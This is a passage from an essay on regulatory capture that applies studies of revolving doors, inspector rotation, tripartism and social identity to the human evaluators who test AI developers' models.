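Short terms don't always prevent capture, because a company can keep up an unspoken deal with one expert after another. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) show this in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*. In their model, a company seeks approval for a product in every round, and each round has a new expert who checks for danger. An expert who finds danger can report it or hide it. The government approves anything the expert doesn't object to, because blocking every product would be worse than the occasional accident. The company makes no explicit offer, but it hires former experts whose reports suited it, and their successors notice. Later experts couldn't learn from a bribe, because the company would have to keep it secret, but anyone can see whom the company hires. If challenged, the company can plausibly say it wanted the person's skills.

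In a simplified version with invented numbers, each approved product earns the company 10, and one product in five is dangerous. The company earns an average of 8 per round if experts are honest and block the dangerous product, and 10 if they stay silent. It can't see what an expert found, so it hires everyone who raised no objection, at a cost of 1 per round beyond what their work is worth, which leaves it with 9. If it stops hiring, it saves 1 now, but later experts see that silence no longer earns them a job and start reporting, so the company loses a net 1 in every round after that. It will keep hiring as long as a gain in the next round is worth at least half as much to it as the same gain today. Replacing the experts faster would change nothing, because each already serves only one round.

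De Chiara and Schwarz suggest barring an expert from joining the company only if the expert reported nothing wrong. An honest expert who finds a fault can then still take a job there, and industry still gets some of the regulator's know-how. They say the rule has a weakness where the firm can influence how dangerous its product is, because the firm might neglect safety to keep experts hirable. AI developers have that influence. The rule would also be hard to apply to AI evaluators, who nearly always find something. A tester could report a trivial flaw, leave out a serious one and remain free to take the job.

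The AI industry meets most of the other conditions for such a deal. A few large companies expect to be around for years, they release models often, and their hiring is public. But we lack evidence that evaluators respond by going easy on them. De Chiara and Schwarz cite research finding that patent examiners, credit analysts and others sometimes favour a future employer and sometimes work harder to impress one.

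### Honest cooperation needs a future too

In the 1980s the political scientist John Scholz described the enforcement of regulations as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A firm can comply in good faith or look for loopholes. An inspector can enforce flexibly, accepting sensible fixes and overlooking trivial breaches, or enforce every rule strictly. Each does best in the short run by exploiting the other's good faith, but both do better when both act in good faith than when both are hostile. If they meet only once, hostility is the likely result. Scholz argued that if they keep meeting, the inspector can follow a rule called tit for tat, which means starting out flexible, punishing a firm that cheats, and returning to flexibility when the cheating stops. The firm then has a reason to comply, and the inspector spends less on catching violations.

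Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, gives an example of what cooperation can achieve. Since 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run programmes in which airlines and their staff can report safety problems without being punished, with narrow exceptions such as criminal behaviour. By one scholar's count the programmes had produced about 900,000 reports, and government auditors concluded that this kind of information could not be obtained any other way. Fatal accidents among commercial carriers have fallen sharply since the 1960s, but Reiss says she can't attribute the fall to voluntary reporting because too much else changed.

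Reiss also describes a case of capture at the same agency. In 2007 it came out that FAA staff had allowed Southwest Airlines to fly aircraft that violated a safety directive, some of them with fatigue cracks, and had warned the airline of coming inspections. An FAA inspector had apparently raised the alarm as early as 2003, but the principal maintenance inspector was close to Southwest's senior management and nothing happened. She concludes that collaboration and capture differ only in degree or in outcome. This may be right as a description, but it doesn't help anyone decide in advance whether an inspector and an airline have become too friendly.

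Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1991) argued in *Tripartism* that the features of regulation that help cooperation develop also help capture and corruption develop. An inspector who has discretion, stays in one post and deals with one industry can reward a firm's good faith, but can also sell leniency. The standard remedies for capture are to limit discretion, give an agency several industries to cover and rotate its staff, but Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that each also makes cooperation harder.

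The FAA could punish airlines, so its promise not to punish was worth something to them. METR, and the British and American institutes in their voluntary testing, lack this advantage because they have no fines to waive. A developer that shares bad news with them must have other reasons, such as wanting the flaw fixed or wanting credit for openness, and those reasons may weaken when the news is worst.

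### How much rotation is too much?

Some arithmetic shows when rotation would break a corrupt deal and leave honest cooperation intact. Suppose a firm and an inspector meet round after round, and each gets 3 per round while both act in good faith. Anyone who exploits the other gets 5 in that round, but good faith then ends for ever and each gets 1 per round. (Scholz's rule is more forgiving.) The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Lasting good faith is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Good faith therefore survives if

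δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Suppose δ is 0.8, so both sides care a good deal about the future, and there is a 30% chance after each round that the agency replaces the inspector. Future rounds count only if the same two people are still dealing with each other, so the effective discount factor falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is still high enough to sustain good faith.

The same formula applies to a secret deal between an inspector and a firm. Here, the inspector cheats by accepting the favour and reporting the violation anyway, and the firm cheats by getting a clean report and breaking its promise. If the payoffs are 6 for cheating, 3 for keeping the deal and 1 after a breakdown, the deal needs a discount factor of at least 0.6. Rotation at 30% ends the deal but not honest cooperation, as supporters of rotation hope.

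But if keeping the deal yields 4 instead of 3, the deal needs a discount factor of only (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4. Rotation at 40% lowers the effective factor to 0.48, which is too low to sustain honest cooperation but high enough to sustain the deal that rotation was meant to prevent.

| Relationship | Payoffs for cheating, keeping faith and breakdown | Discount factor needed | Rotation it can survive if δ = 0.8 |
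|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cooperation | 5, 3, 1 | 0.5 | Up to 37.5% per round |
| Modest secret deal | 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | Up to 25% |
| Lucrative secret deal | 6, 4, 1 | 0.4 | Up to 50% |

A rotation rate between 25% and 37.5% ends the modest deal without ending cooperation. No rate does this for the lucrative deal, and lucrative deals usually harm the public most.

A reward for reporting, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, can help. Suppose the government pays an inspector 2 for exposing a hidden violation. Betraying the lucrative deal is now worth 8 to the inspector, so the deal needs a factor of at least (8 − 4)/(8 − 1), or about 0.57. The reward alone doesn't end the deal, since 0.57 is below 0.8, and neither does 30% rotation alone. Together they do, because rotation lowers the factor to 0.56, and honest cooperation survives. But if inspectors could also earn the reward by writing up trivial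 breaches at firms that had acted in good faith, the payoff for exploiting such a firm would rise from 5 to 7. Honest cooperation would then need a factor of 0.67, so the reward and rotation together would end it too.

All of this assumes that a successor has no knowledge of the earlier relationship and no stake in it. But an inspector can note in the file that a firm reports its own faults promptly, and the successor can continue to cooperate on that basis, so honest cooperation may survive more rotation than the arithmetic implies. Nobody would record a secret deal in the file, but De Chiara and Schwarz show that each new expert can learn from a company's hiring record how it treats experts who were lenient.

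In AI, the assumption looks weakest for organisations. If METR replaced all six of its people at Anthropic, the newcomers would not inherit their predecessors' friendships, but METR would still receive free access from Anthropic and hope to be invited back. Rotating individuals could therefore reduce cultural capture but do little about incentive capture. Rotating organisations would address incentive capture, but few organisations could take METR's place, and each would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Direct measurements of rotation's effects come from other fields, mainly inspection and auditing.

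The example also treats the two sides as equals, which AI evaluators and developers are not. Suppose a developer still gets 2.5 per round after falling out with its evaluator, because it can keep releasing models. The developer then needs a discount factor of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8 to keep acting in good faith, so the slightest rotation would end cooperation. If breakdown were worth 3 or more to the developer, no amount of patience would be enough. The evaluator may lose access to the only models worth testing if the relationship breaks down, so it will work hard to preserve the relationship, while the developer has much less reason to.

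### A third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite's solution, which they call *tripartism*, is to bring a third party into the relationship. The government gives a public interest group, such as a trade union or a consumer organisation, a seat at the negotiations, all the information the regulator has, and the same power to take the firm to court. An inspector can still overlook a trivial breach in return for quick repairs, and can explain this to the group. But if an inspector overlooks a serious breach in return for a favour, the group will know about it and can take the firm to court itself. The regulator and the firm keep the benefits of dealing with each other for years, while the firm has to win over the group as well as the regulator.

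The economists' models support part of this. Estache and Wren-Lewis review work in which a government uses two supervisors who both receive the same evidence and cannot conspire with each other. Each expects the other to report it, so paying either one for silence is pointless. Laffont and Tirole argued in a later book that a consumer group helps only if it brings its own information and so acts as a second supervisor. A group that took part without access to the evidence could only complain.

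A firm can capture the public interest group as well. The group's officers may want jobs, funding or continued access, just as an inspector does, and Estache and Wren-Lewis warn that consumer advocates may act corruptly. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed keeping the group's seat open to challenge, so that a rival could expose and replace a complacent group. That is a reasonable safeguard where there are several capable rivals. They also thought that some capture could be good for the public, and Reiss cites them when she argues that a close relationship sometimes gives better results than the realistic alternatives.

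An interest group can also do harm without being co-opted by the firm. Laffont and Tirole found that pressure from different interest groups may add up instead of cancelling out. In one version of their model, the monopoly pollutes and local environmentalists want it to produce less. The firm gains if the agency hides evidence that its costs are low. The environmentalists gain if the agency hides evidence that its costs are high, because a Congress that is unsure about costs settles for lower output. Both gain from keeping Congress uninformed, and the better organised the environmentalists are, the more profit the low-cost firm keeps. The result depends on the firm being indispensable, and may reverse if Congress can shut it down.

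Something similar could happen in AI. A developer would prefer to keep an alarming test result private, and a group that wants development to stop might prefer to keep a reassuring one private. If both had influence over an evaluator, the public could end up less informed than if neither did. This is a reason to let the third party publish and question findings but give it no say in what the evaluator releases.

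Current AI arrangements have some elements of tripartism. Anthropic has given both the British and American institutes continuing access, so where they test the same models, each has reason to expect the other to notice a serious flaw. OpenAI's four assessors are a weaker example because they examine different things. If Transluce missed or played down a problem in OpenAI's own alignment tests, Goodfire would not necessarily see it. Estache and Wren-Lewis mention that splitting up information may help by leaving each supervisor with less to sell, but it also removes the cross-check.

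The bigger obstacle is secrecy. Full tripartism would give a public interest group access to everything the evaluator sees, but METR's embedded team is currently not allowed to share its evidence even with METR colleagues. A developer would agree to include the group only if it accepted similar confidentiality rules, and it would then have access that it could lose. Replacing it with a rival would mean trusting another organisation with the same secrets. Also, few groups have the staff to make sense of the material.

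## Do overseers come to identify with the people they oversee?

In the economists' models, an inspector who trades leniency for favours knows that the report is false. Kwak worries more about inspectors who believe their reports, but go easy on a firm because they have come to think of its people as their own. Psychologists call this *identification*, the degree to which a person thinks of a group as "we". A bonus for exposing violations would do little to prevent it, because the inspector doesn't think there is anything to expose. Kwak adds that a regulator who sells decisions will also sell them to a higher bidder, but one who has absorbed an industry's outlook is unlikely to drop it for a better offer or a better argument, because they can't easily tell where it came from.

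### How a group becomes "we"

Social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel and others developed in the 1970s, holds that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to. Everyone belongs to several groups, and the one most prominent in a given situation most influences what they think and do. A bank supervisor may be an official, an economist and a former banker, and may act more like one or another depending on who else is present.

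In experiments, people favour their own group even when they were sorted into it at random or by some trivial trait. In one experiment that Kwak cites, volunteers playing games for money gave more to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less readily. Another study found that Swiss officer candidates whom the army had randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than others. Because the assignment was random, belonging to the platoon must have made the difference. But these were games between equals for small stakes, and an inspector has rules, records and a boss to discourage favouritism.

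Kwak thinks something similar happens to regulators through identity, status and relationships. Regulators trust people they see as members of their own group, and their identity also includes how they see their own role. A regulator who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will be more open to a bank's argument that unlimited late fees make credit cheaper than one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary borrowers, even if both want borrowers to be better off. Similarly, an AI evaluator who sees the job as helping a developer launch safely might read an ambiguous test result differently from one who sees it as deciding whether the launch should happen.

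Kwak tells a story about staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visiting a large bank in 2010. A bank executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, explaining that they worked for the bank's existing regulator, which kept staff on the premises. One remark proves little, and the person may only have meant that they were not with the visitors. But embedded AI evaluators will be in the same position whenever outsiders come to the company.

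People defer to those with high status, even when that status has nothing to do with the question at hand. In one experiment, researchers labelled some volunteers "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, and other players then offered them more money in a bargaining game. Before the 2008 crisis, finance had wealth, glamour and a mathematical theory backed by Nobel laureates. Regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and new models that famous economists endorsed.

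Relationships matter because people care what those they see regularly think of them. In one study, supermarket cashiers' pace depended on how productive the colleagues behind them were, since those colleagues could watch them. This effect did not appear when their shifts seldom overlapped. Kwak also quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who felt more sympathy for US Treasury officials after meeting them in 2009 and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little". Kwak attended a similar meeting and reports that cookies were the only material benefit.

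Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble the industry's representatives and know them socially, where the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can share, and where the issues are technical and it is unclear who gains. Oversight of advanced AI arguably meets all these conditions. But these are predictions, and Kwak admits that data to test them, such as how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children, are hard to find.

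### Asking bank supervisors whether they say "we"

Researchers can, however, ask regulators how they feel about the industry. In *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) did this at the two Dutch financial authorities. The central bank checks that banks, insurers and pension funds are sound, and the other authority polices how financial firms behave. They sent an anonymous questionnaire to every employee who supervised the sector and analysed 254 responses.

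Six statements adapted from an established psychological scale measured identification with the financial sector. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed, for example, that criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult, or that they usually said "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. Identification with the sector averaged 3.2, below the midpoint of 4, compared with 4.8 for their own authority and 4.5 for the profession of supervisor. The typical Dutch supervisor therefore did not think of the banks as "we". Supervisors who identified more with the sector had, on average, worked in it longer.

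Veltrop and de Haan report standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations higher or lower the outcome is when the predictor is one standard deviation higher and the other measured factors are the same.

| Relationship | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Years worked in the financial sector beforehand, and identification with it | 0.18 |
| Years worked as a supervisor, and identification with the sector | 0.14 |
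| Identification with the sector, and performance as a supervisor | −0.17 |
| The same, among supervisors with a weak professional identity | about −0.37 |
| The same, among supervisors with a strong professional identity | about −0.03 |

The last two figures come from the model in which the coefficient is −0.20 for a supervisor with average professional identity and shifts by 0.17 for each standard deviation above or below that average.

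The effects are small. One standard deviation of industry experience, about six years, is associated with less than a fifth of a point more identification with the industry on the seven-point scale. Each additional point of identification is associated with performance only about 0.12 points lower. Without adjustment, identification and performance are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. The negative link appears only when comparing supervisors with similar professional identity. Supervisors who felt close to the industry also tended to feel close to their profession, and those who felt close to their profession rated their own work more highly. Adjusting for professional identity is legitimate, but the finding depends on it.

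The measure of performance is a bigger weakness. Because the survey was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan couldn't collect ratings from managers, so they asked supervisors how their boss would rate them. The average answer was 6.1 out of 7. The answers correlated only weakly (0.17) with the supervisors' formal annual evaluations, which several supervisors declined to disclose. The statements they rated were also general, such as whether the person adequately completes assigned duties. A supervisor could complete every duty on time and still always give a bank the benefit of the doubt, and a boss who shared the industry's outlook might not object.

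The survey also measured everything at the same time, so it can't show what came first. Supervisors who are struggling at the authority might grow fonder of their old industry. Veltrop and de Haan reply that years in the industry came before the current job, and that they get the same result when they use those years to isolate the part of identification that performance could not have caused. This works only if a banking career affects a supervisor's performance only through identification, which is unlikely, since it also brings expertise. Their defence of the finding on professional identity is better. Answering every question in the same mood can create false correlations between two scales, but not a false interaction of the kind they found.

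Veltrop and colleagues later tested the idea again in *Supervising Your In-Group?*, using a survey and an experiment with supervisors at two Dutch agencies. This time they measured leniency, which is much closer to capture than general job performance is. They report that identification with the sector leads to lenient supervision, and that industry experience fosters leniency indirectly, by way of identification. They also report that this indirect effect is weaker for supervisors with a strong professional identity. The agreement with the earlier paper is reassuring, but both papers come from the same research programme and the same small country, and leniency in a survey or experiment may not carry over to decisions about real banks.

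### Do friendly inspectors inspect less strictly?

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) compared the attitudes of government inspectors of Australian nursing homes with their enforcement. John Braithwaite also co-wrote the tripartism proposal. The study found that what critics call capture was three attitudes that did not form a single trait: identification with the industry, sympathy with particular homes' problems in meeting the standards, and a lack of toughness.

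Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry held less tough views on enforcement. Hoping for a future job in the industry predicted identification and sympathy, but having had a past job there did not. This complicates the Dutch results, because Veltrop and de Haan asked only about past jobs. Some of the former bankers in their study may have felt close to the industry because they hoped to return to it, which would make identification hard to separate from career incentives.

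The inspectors' attitudes, career histories and career hopes explained little about how tough their enforcement was in practice. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation and is not a lasting trait fixed by a person's background. They therefore thought it a mistake to bar people from moving between the industry and the inspectorate.

One reason for the weak link may be that the Australian system left inspectors little room to act on their feelings. In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) report that the reliability of compliance ratings between different raters was 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In *Biases in supervision*, Jansen and Aelen (2015), both on the staff of the Dutch central bank, argue that bias has less scope where rules and facts are detailed and clear. They cite research in which American military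 judges, who work under a very detailed code, relied less on intuition than many other judges. AI evaluators have no such code and must decide which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model and what counts as alarming, so their sympathies could affect their work more than those of the nursing home inspectors did.

Inspectors can also be lenient without liking the industry. *Regulating Aged Care* describes an American nursing home where a paramedic complained that two nurses had stood waiting for an ambulance instead of trying to revive a patient, who died. Inspectors found rodent droppings and medication sheets that a doctor and a pharmacist had signed before anyone filled them in. They believed the home should probably close, but their response was weak because a lawyer had recently given them a gruelling time in another enforcement case and they didn't want to go through that again.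 An outsider might have blamed a close relationship with the owners. An AI evaluator who softened a report after a hostile exchange with a company's lawyers would also look as if the company had captured them.

The best evidence of identification in real inspections comes from a recent study of ships. In *Mitigating ingroup bias in regulatory firms*, Park, Lee and Hahl (2025) used the records of a private firm that inspects vessels and cargo in port, covering 24,650 inspections of 462 vessels by 86 inspectors. All the inspectors were nationals of the country where they worked, and on average they inspected domestic clients' ships less rigorously than foreign clients' ships. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Why Do Regulatory Firms Sometimes Underperform?*, the inspectors did not need a financial motive or an existing relationship with the client to show this bias, and shared nationality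 was apparently enough.

Inspectors were more lenient with domestic ships until a large maritime accident, and then became stricter with them than with foreign ones. Park and colleagues attribute the change to a loss of trust in clients from the inspectors' own country. That seems plausible, but the new pattern was not obviously fairer, because if the inspectors had misjudged domestic ships before the accident, they may have misjudged them afterwards too.

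Park and colleagues measured strictness by the length of an inspection, but a short inspection might also be an efficient one. Inspectors may need less time with domestic ships because they know the ships, crews and paperwork better, much as Carpenter's drug regulator needs less time with a familiar firm. If this explained the results, all inspectors should have finished domestic ships sooner. But those with a strong sense of professionalism were equally strict with domestic and foreign clients, and only the less professional ones were more lenient towards domestic clients. The records come from one firm in one region, however. The study shows that a sense of "we" can change how people inspect, but not that working with a client creates it, because the inspectors already had their nationality when they started the job.

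### Can professional identity protect against bias?

In both the Dutch survey and the shipping records, the overseers with the strongest professional identity showed little or no sign of the bias. Professional identity also seems to have kept ship inspectors more consistent after the accident, since it was mainly the less professional ones who became stricter with domestic ships. Veltrop and de Haan suggest that agencies build this identity through induction programmes, follow-up courses and professional associations, which they think is more feasible than reducing contact with the industry.

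Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, is more sceptical. In *The Professionalism Paradox* (2022), she argues that people who think of themselves as highly professional often have only a shallow idea of what professionalism means, which can make them more vulnerable to conflicts of interest. She warns against relying on people's values at the expense of monitoring and outside controls. Her argument is a problem for the Dutch survey, which asked how strongly supervisors identified with other supervisors, not whether they kept to professional standards. Someone with a flattering view of their own professionalism would probably also expect a good rating from their boss. The shipping study is less open to this objection because its outcome was recorded inspection time, not the inspectors' opinion of themselves.

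The effect of a professional identity also depends on the profession's norms, which outsiders can misjudge. In experiments by Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2017), bank employees took significantly less risk in an investment task with real money when they had first been reminded of their professional identity. They should have taken more if banking norms encourage recklessness, as many people assumed after the financial crisis.

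Veltrop and de Haan think professional identity counteracts Dutch supervisors' identification with the industry because supervisors and bankers are in many respects rival groups. AI evaluation, by contrast, is too new to have much of a separate profession. METR's staff and Anthropic's own risk assessors do similar work, and both may well think of themselves simply as AI safety researchers. A strong professional identity could then draw an evaluator closer to the company's safety staff. It might still help the evaluator stand up to the company's executives if the safety staff agree with the evaluator, but it would do little to make the evaluator question the safety staff's work.

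A cheaper approach is to remind inspectors of their duty to be impartial. Anisah Anwari and Diogo Souza Monteiro of Newcastle University have registered an experiment on this, *Ingroup Bias in Regulatory Enforcement and Implications for Food Integrity* (2026), which they planned to finish by the end of December 2026. They will randomly assign online volunteers to a blue or green group and ask some to act as food inspectors. In each of ten rounds, an inspector will divide five units of monitoring among four producers, two from each group. Half of the sessions will include a reminder based on an international standard for inspection bodies. Producers will get new temporary identities each round so that inspectors can't form a view of any one of them. The experiment should therefore isolate the effect of a group label alone, but it won't test the effect of the friendships and trust that months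 of joint work would build.

### Past jobs and present colleagues

Most of this research concerns characteristics overseers had before taking the job, such as their nationality or former career. Past employment gets the most attention, partly because it is easy to look up. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues found that up to one in three executive directors at Europe's national banking supervisors had worked in the industry they supervised or a closely connected one. Bank valuations responded more favourably to the appointment of these directors than to the appointment of directors with no background in finance. Colonnello and colleagues attribute this to the directors' closeness to the banks, not to superior expertise. Investors therefore seem to expect former insiders to be good for banks, although they could be wrong about how those directors will behave.

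For joint work, the important question is whether overseers' identification grows while they are in the job. The only direct evidence in these studies is a coefficient of 0.14 between years as a supervisor and identification with the sector, which is statistically significant and nearly as large as the one for past employment. Yet Veltrop and de Haan write in their discussion that time at the authority does not affect identification, and they use this as an argument against rotating staff. Their table doesn't support that statement. The unadjusted correlation, though, is 0.12, just short of the usual threshold for significance, so the survey seems to offer weak evidence that identification rises with time in office.

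Even that sign might come from selection, because supervisors who feel little sympathy for the industry may be more likely to leave. Veltrop and de Haan questioned each supervisor once, so they compared long-serving supervisors with newer colleagues instead of following the same people over time. Makkai and Braithwaite found a similar pattern of departures in Australia, where tougher inspectors were more likely than softer ones to quit the agency. An inspectorate can therefore become more lenient even if nobody in it changes their mind. The same could happen to a team of embedded AI evaluators if the members who clash most with the company are the first to ask for other work.

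## Does an inspector who keeps returning find less?

Unlike the Dutch survey, inspection records allow a comparison over time, because they show what one inspector reported on the first, second and fifth visits to a site and what a successor reported afterwards. They can also be used to test rotation, which in theory can break up a corrupt deal between an inspector and a firm. In several industries, inspectors who return to a site report fewer problems, but it is much harder to tell whether they have become more lenient.

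### Florida's restaurant inspectors

Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 unannounced inspections of Florida restaurants between 2004 and 2010. The state's 358 inspectors worked through a fixed list of 55 items, from food temperature to fire extinguishers, and a restaurant typically saw the same inspector three or four times before a new one arrived. Inspectors reported an average of 9.36 violations on their first visit to a restaurant, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors.

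Reported violations jump when a new inspector arrives, drop sharply when the same inspector returns about six months later, and then hardly change. In one of Jin and Lee's worked examples, an inspector reports 0.29 fewer critical violations (the most serious kind, such as signs of rodents) on the second visit than on the first, but only 0.013 fewer on the third than on the second. The average is 1.62 critical violations.

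Jin and Lee found little sign that the gap arose because the state sent newcomers to the dirtiest restaurants. Most inspectors covered a few postal districts near home, and newcomers tended to arrive because someone had retired or the state had hired staff. No single restaurant could influence those staff changes, so Jin and Lee used them to isolate arrivals unrelated to a restaurant's record, and found that the newcomers still reported more violations.

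They considered two explanations. A restaurant may tailor its compliance to the inspector it expects. If she cares about bathrooms and ignores food temperatures, the owner scrubs the bathrooms, and a successor who carries a thermometer finds plenty to write up. Or inspectors may pay less attention after the first visit, checking every corner once and then going back mainly to the places where they found problems. To separate the two, Jin and Lee estimated an equation that in simplified form is

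log λ = a·New + s + h·(s − p) + other factors

where λ is the number of violations in one category that the inspector can be expected to report, New is 1 on a first visit and 0 otherwise, s is the inspector's usual strictness in that category across all restaurants, and p is the previous inspector's strictness. If restaurants tailor their compliance, h should be positive, because a newcomer much stricter than her predecessor catches the owner unprepared. If attention declines, a should be positive whoever came before.

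Inspectors differed greatly in strictness, but h was small. A newcomer 65% stricter than her predecessor on critical violations found only 1.9% more than if the restaurant had expected her. For the other two categories, the effect was zero or had the wrong sign. The first-visit effect, a, was much larger. Newcomers reported 13% to 18% more violations, depending on the category, than an inspector making a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this effect to attention and estimate that it explains about half to two-thirds of the raw gap.

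Jin and Lee did not observe attention. They use the word for what remains after allowing for differences in strictness, so it would also include an inspector who noticed a problem and let it go. It may also include some tailoring, because an owner can cater to an inspector's taste for one item within a category. When Jin and Lee examined four frequently cited items separately, the gap between inspectors new to a restaurant and returning ones ranged from 3.8% to 16.7%, and for three of the four it was smaller than in the category as a whole. Inspectors with no more than 30 inspections behind them reported 18% to 27% more violations, and inspectors reported fewer as the working day went on. Both results fit an explanation based on attention, but neither has anything to do with knowing a particular restaurant.

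Jin and Lee say they rule out capture, but they argue this from the agency's rules without testing it. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate branch of the agency set it. The expected fine was therefore about $14 per inspection, which is hardly worth a bribe. An owner who wanted to bribe an inspector would also have had reason to do so on the first visit. This is a good argument against incentive capture, but it doesn't address cultural capture, which needs no bribe. The timing counts somewhat against cultural capture too, since most of the drop had happened by the second visit, when the inspector and the manager had met only once.

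Jin and Lee simulated two reforms. One assigned inspectors to restaurants at random within each district, which raised the share of first visits from 27% to more than 80%. The other kept the real assignments but made every inspector as strict as either the average inspector or the strictest one.

| Average violations reported per inspection | Critical | Risk factors | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
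| Actual assignments | 1.62 | 2.54 | 3.75 |
| Random assignment | 1.90 | 2.92 | 4.17 |
| Everyone as strict as the average inspector | 1.49 | 2.53 | 3.50 |
| Everyone as strict as the strictest inspector | 5.02 | 8.81 | 9.38 |

Random assignment raised reported violations by 11% to 18%. Having every inspector match the strictest one raised them by 12 to 17 times as much, so Jin and Lee conclude that training is more cost-effective than rotation unless it costs more than 12 to 17 times as much. This comparison favors training, because no course is likely to make all 357 inspectors as strict as the strictest one, and some of the violations that inspector reports may be trivial. Training everyone to the average standard would slightly reduce reported violations.

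### Private auditors in factories

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studies auditors who are more like outside AI evaluators, because they worked for a private company without legal powers. Clothing, toy and electronics brands use such companies to check their suppliers for abuses such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits. The paper covers 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

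Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or 6.2 instead of 6.5. This gap is much smaller than the one in Florida, perhaps partly because a team counted as returning if just one member had been there before. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time, and managers at the auditing company told them teams were chosen for their languages and availability, so the result probably isn't due to the company sending returning auditors to better factories.

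The 4% is also separate from a larger decline in violations over successive audits, which occurred whoever did the work. Auditors found 0.9 fewer violations in a factory's second audit than in its first, 1.3 fewer in the third than in the second, and 0.6 fewer in the fourth than in the third. Some of that decline is presumably real improvement, and some may be factories learning what to hide. A researcher who only compared early audits with late ones would have attributed the whole decline to the auditor's familiarity with the factory.

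Who paid for the audit had twice the effect of whether an inspector returned. Audits recorded 8% fewer violations, 5.9 instead of 6.5, when the supplier or its agent paid instead of the brand, which agrees with a randomised experiment on auditors' pay in the Indian state of Gujarat. Teams also recorded 0.14 more violations for each extra in-house course their best-trained member had taken, or about one more for nine courses than for two. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference.

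Short and colleagues admit that they cannot identify why returning auditors report less. Boredom would explain the finding as well as capture by clients would. In *Monitoring the Monitors*, a summary for readers interested in corporate governance, they nevertheless present the result as support for rotating auditors "to prevent capture by long-term clients".

In *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (2023), Palmarozzo, working with Short and Toffel, distinguished *shilling*, which is covering up for the audited firm, from *shirking*, which is cutting corners to save effort. An auditor with no ties to the firm has less reason to shill but may find it easier to shirk, since nobody close to the work is checking. At a global clothing brand, they found that the brand's own employees recorded more violations at suppliers than outside auditing firms did. The outside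 firms did better where the brand also had its own staff auditing in the same market. Changing the auditing firm offset the decline in strictness, beyond the benefit of changing the individual auditor.

The closest parallel to the brand would be a government or large customer that kept its own testers and used them alongside METR. The brand was not itself being inspected, so these results don't support letting AI developers test themselves. The result on changing firms supports the suspicion that replacing METR's six people at Anthropic would achieve less than replacing METR, although the brand had several auditing firms to choose from.

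### Recalls and accidents

Counting violations can't show what an inspector missed. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, used product recalls instead, studying 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants and those plants' recalls between 2000 and 2006. According to CTE's *UI study* (2017), a good result from an investigator new to the plant was associated with a 31% lower risk of recall than a poor result. If the investigator had been there before, the result did not predict recalls.

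The recall risk was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third, whatever the investigator concluded. The third-visit figure is uncertain because the online appendix lists only 171 third visits, compared with 3,197 first visits. Still, if returning investigators were finding less because plants had improved, recalls should have fallen. Siemsen suggested that a plant may relax its standards once its managers know the investigator.

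Other explanations remain possible. If the FDA often sent the same investigator back to plants with lingering problems, those plants would have had more recalls anyway. Manufacturers also usually start recalls themselves, so a more candid manufacturer can have a worse record. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* relays an estimate that never sending an investigator to the same plant twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. That is cheap if familiarity causes the recalls, but the estimate leaves out any cost of using investigators who don't know the plant.

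*The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) studies a case in which inspectors became less familiar with the sites they inspected, for reasons unrelated to the sites. In October 2003 the American offshore regulator closed its inspection office in Corpus Christi, Texas, and ran all inspections in the area from Lake Jackson. Relative to the rest of the Gulf of Mexico, the inspectors sent to the area's oil and gas platforms after the closure had made an average of 0.88 fewer visits to the same platform in the previous five years. They ordered 0.23 more equipment shutdowns per inspection, a large increase against an average of 0.37. Warnings and orders to shut down a whole platform did not change significantly.

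The unadjusted figures make this less clear-cut. In the affected area, equipment shutdowns rose from 0.38 to 0.46 per inspection, while elsewhere they fell from 0.42 to 0.29. More than half of the estimated effect comes from the fall elsewhere, and the estimate is right only if the Texas platforms would otherwise have followed the same downward trend. Muehlenbachs and colleagues show that the number of repeat visits moved together in the two areas before 2003, which is reassuring but doesn't establish that shutdowns did too.

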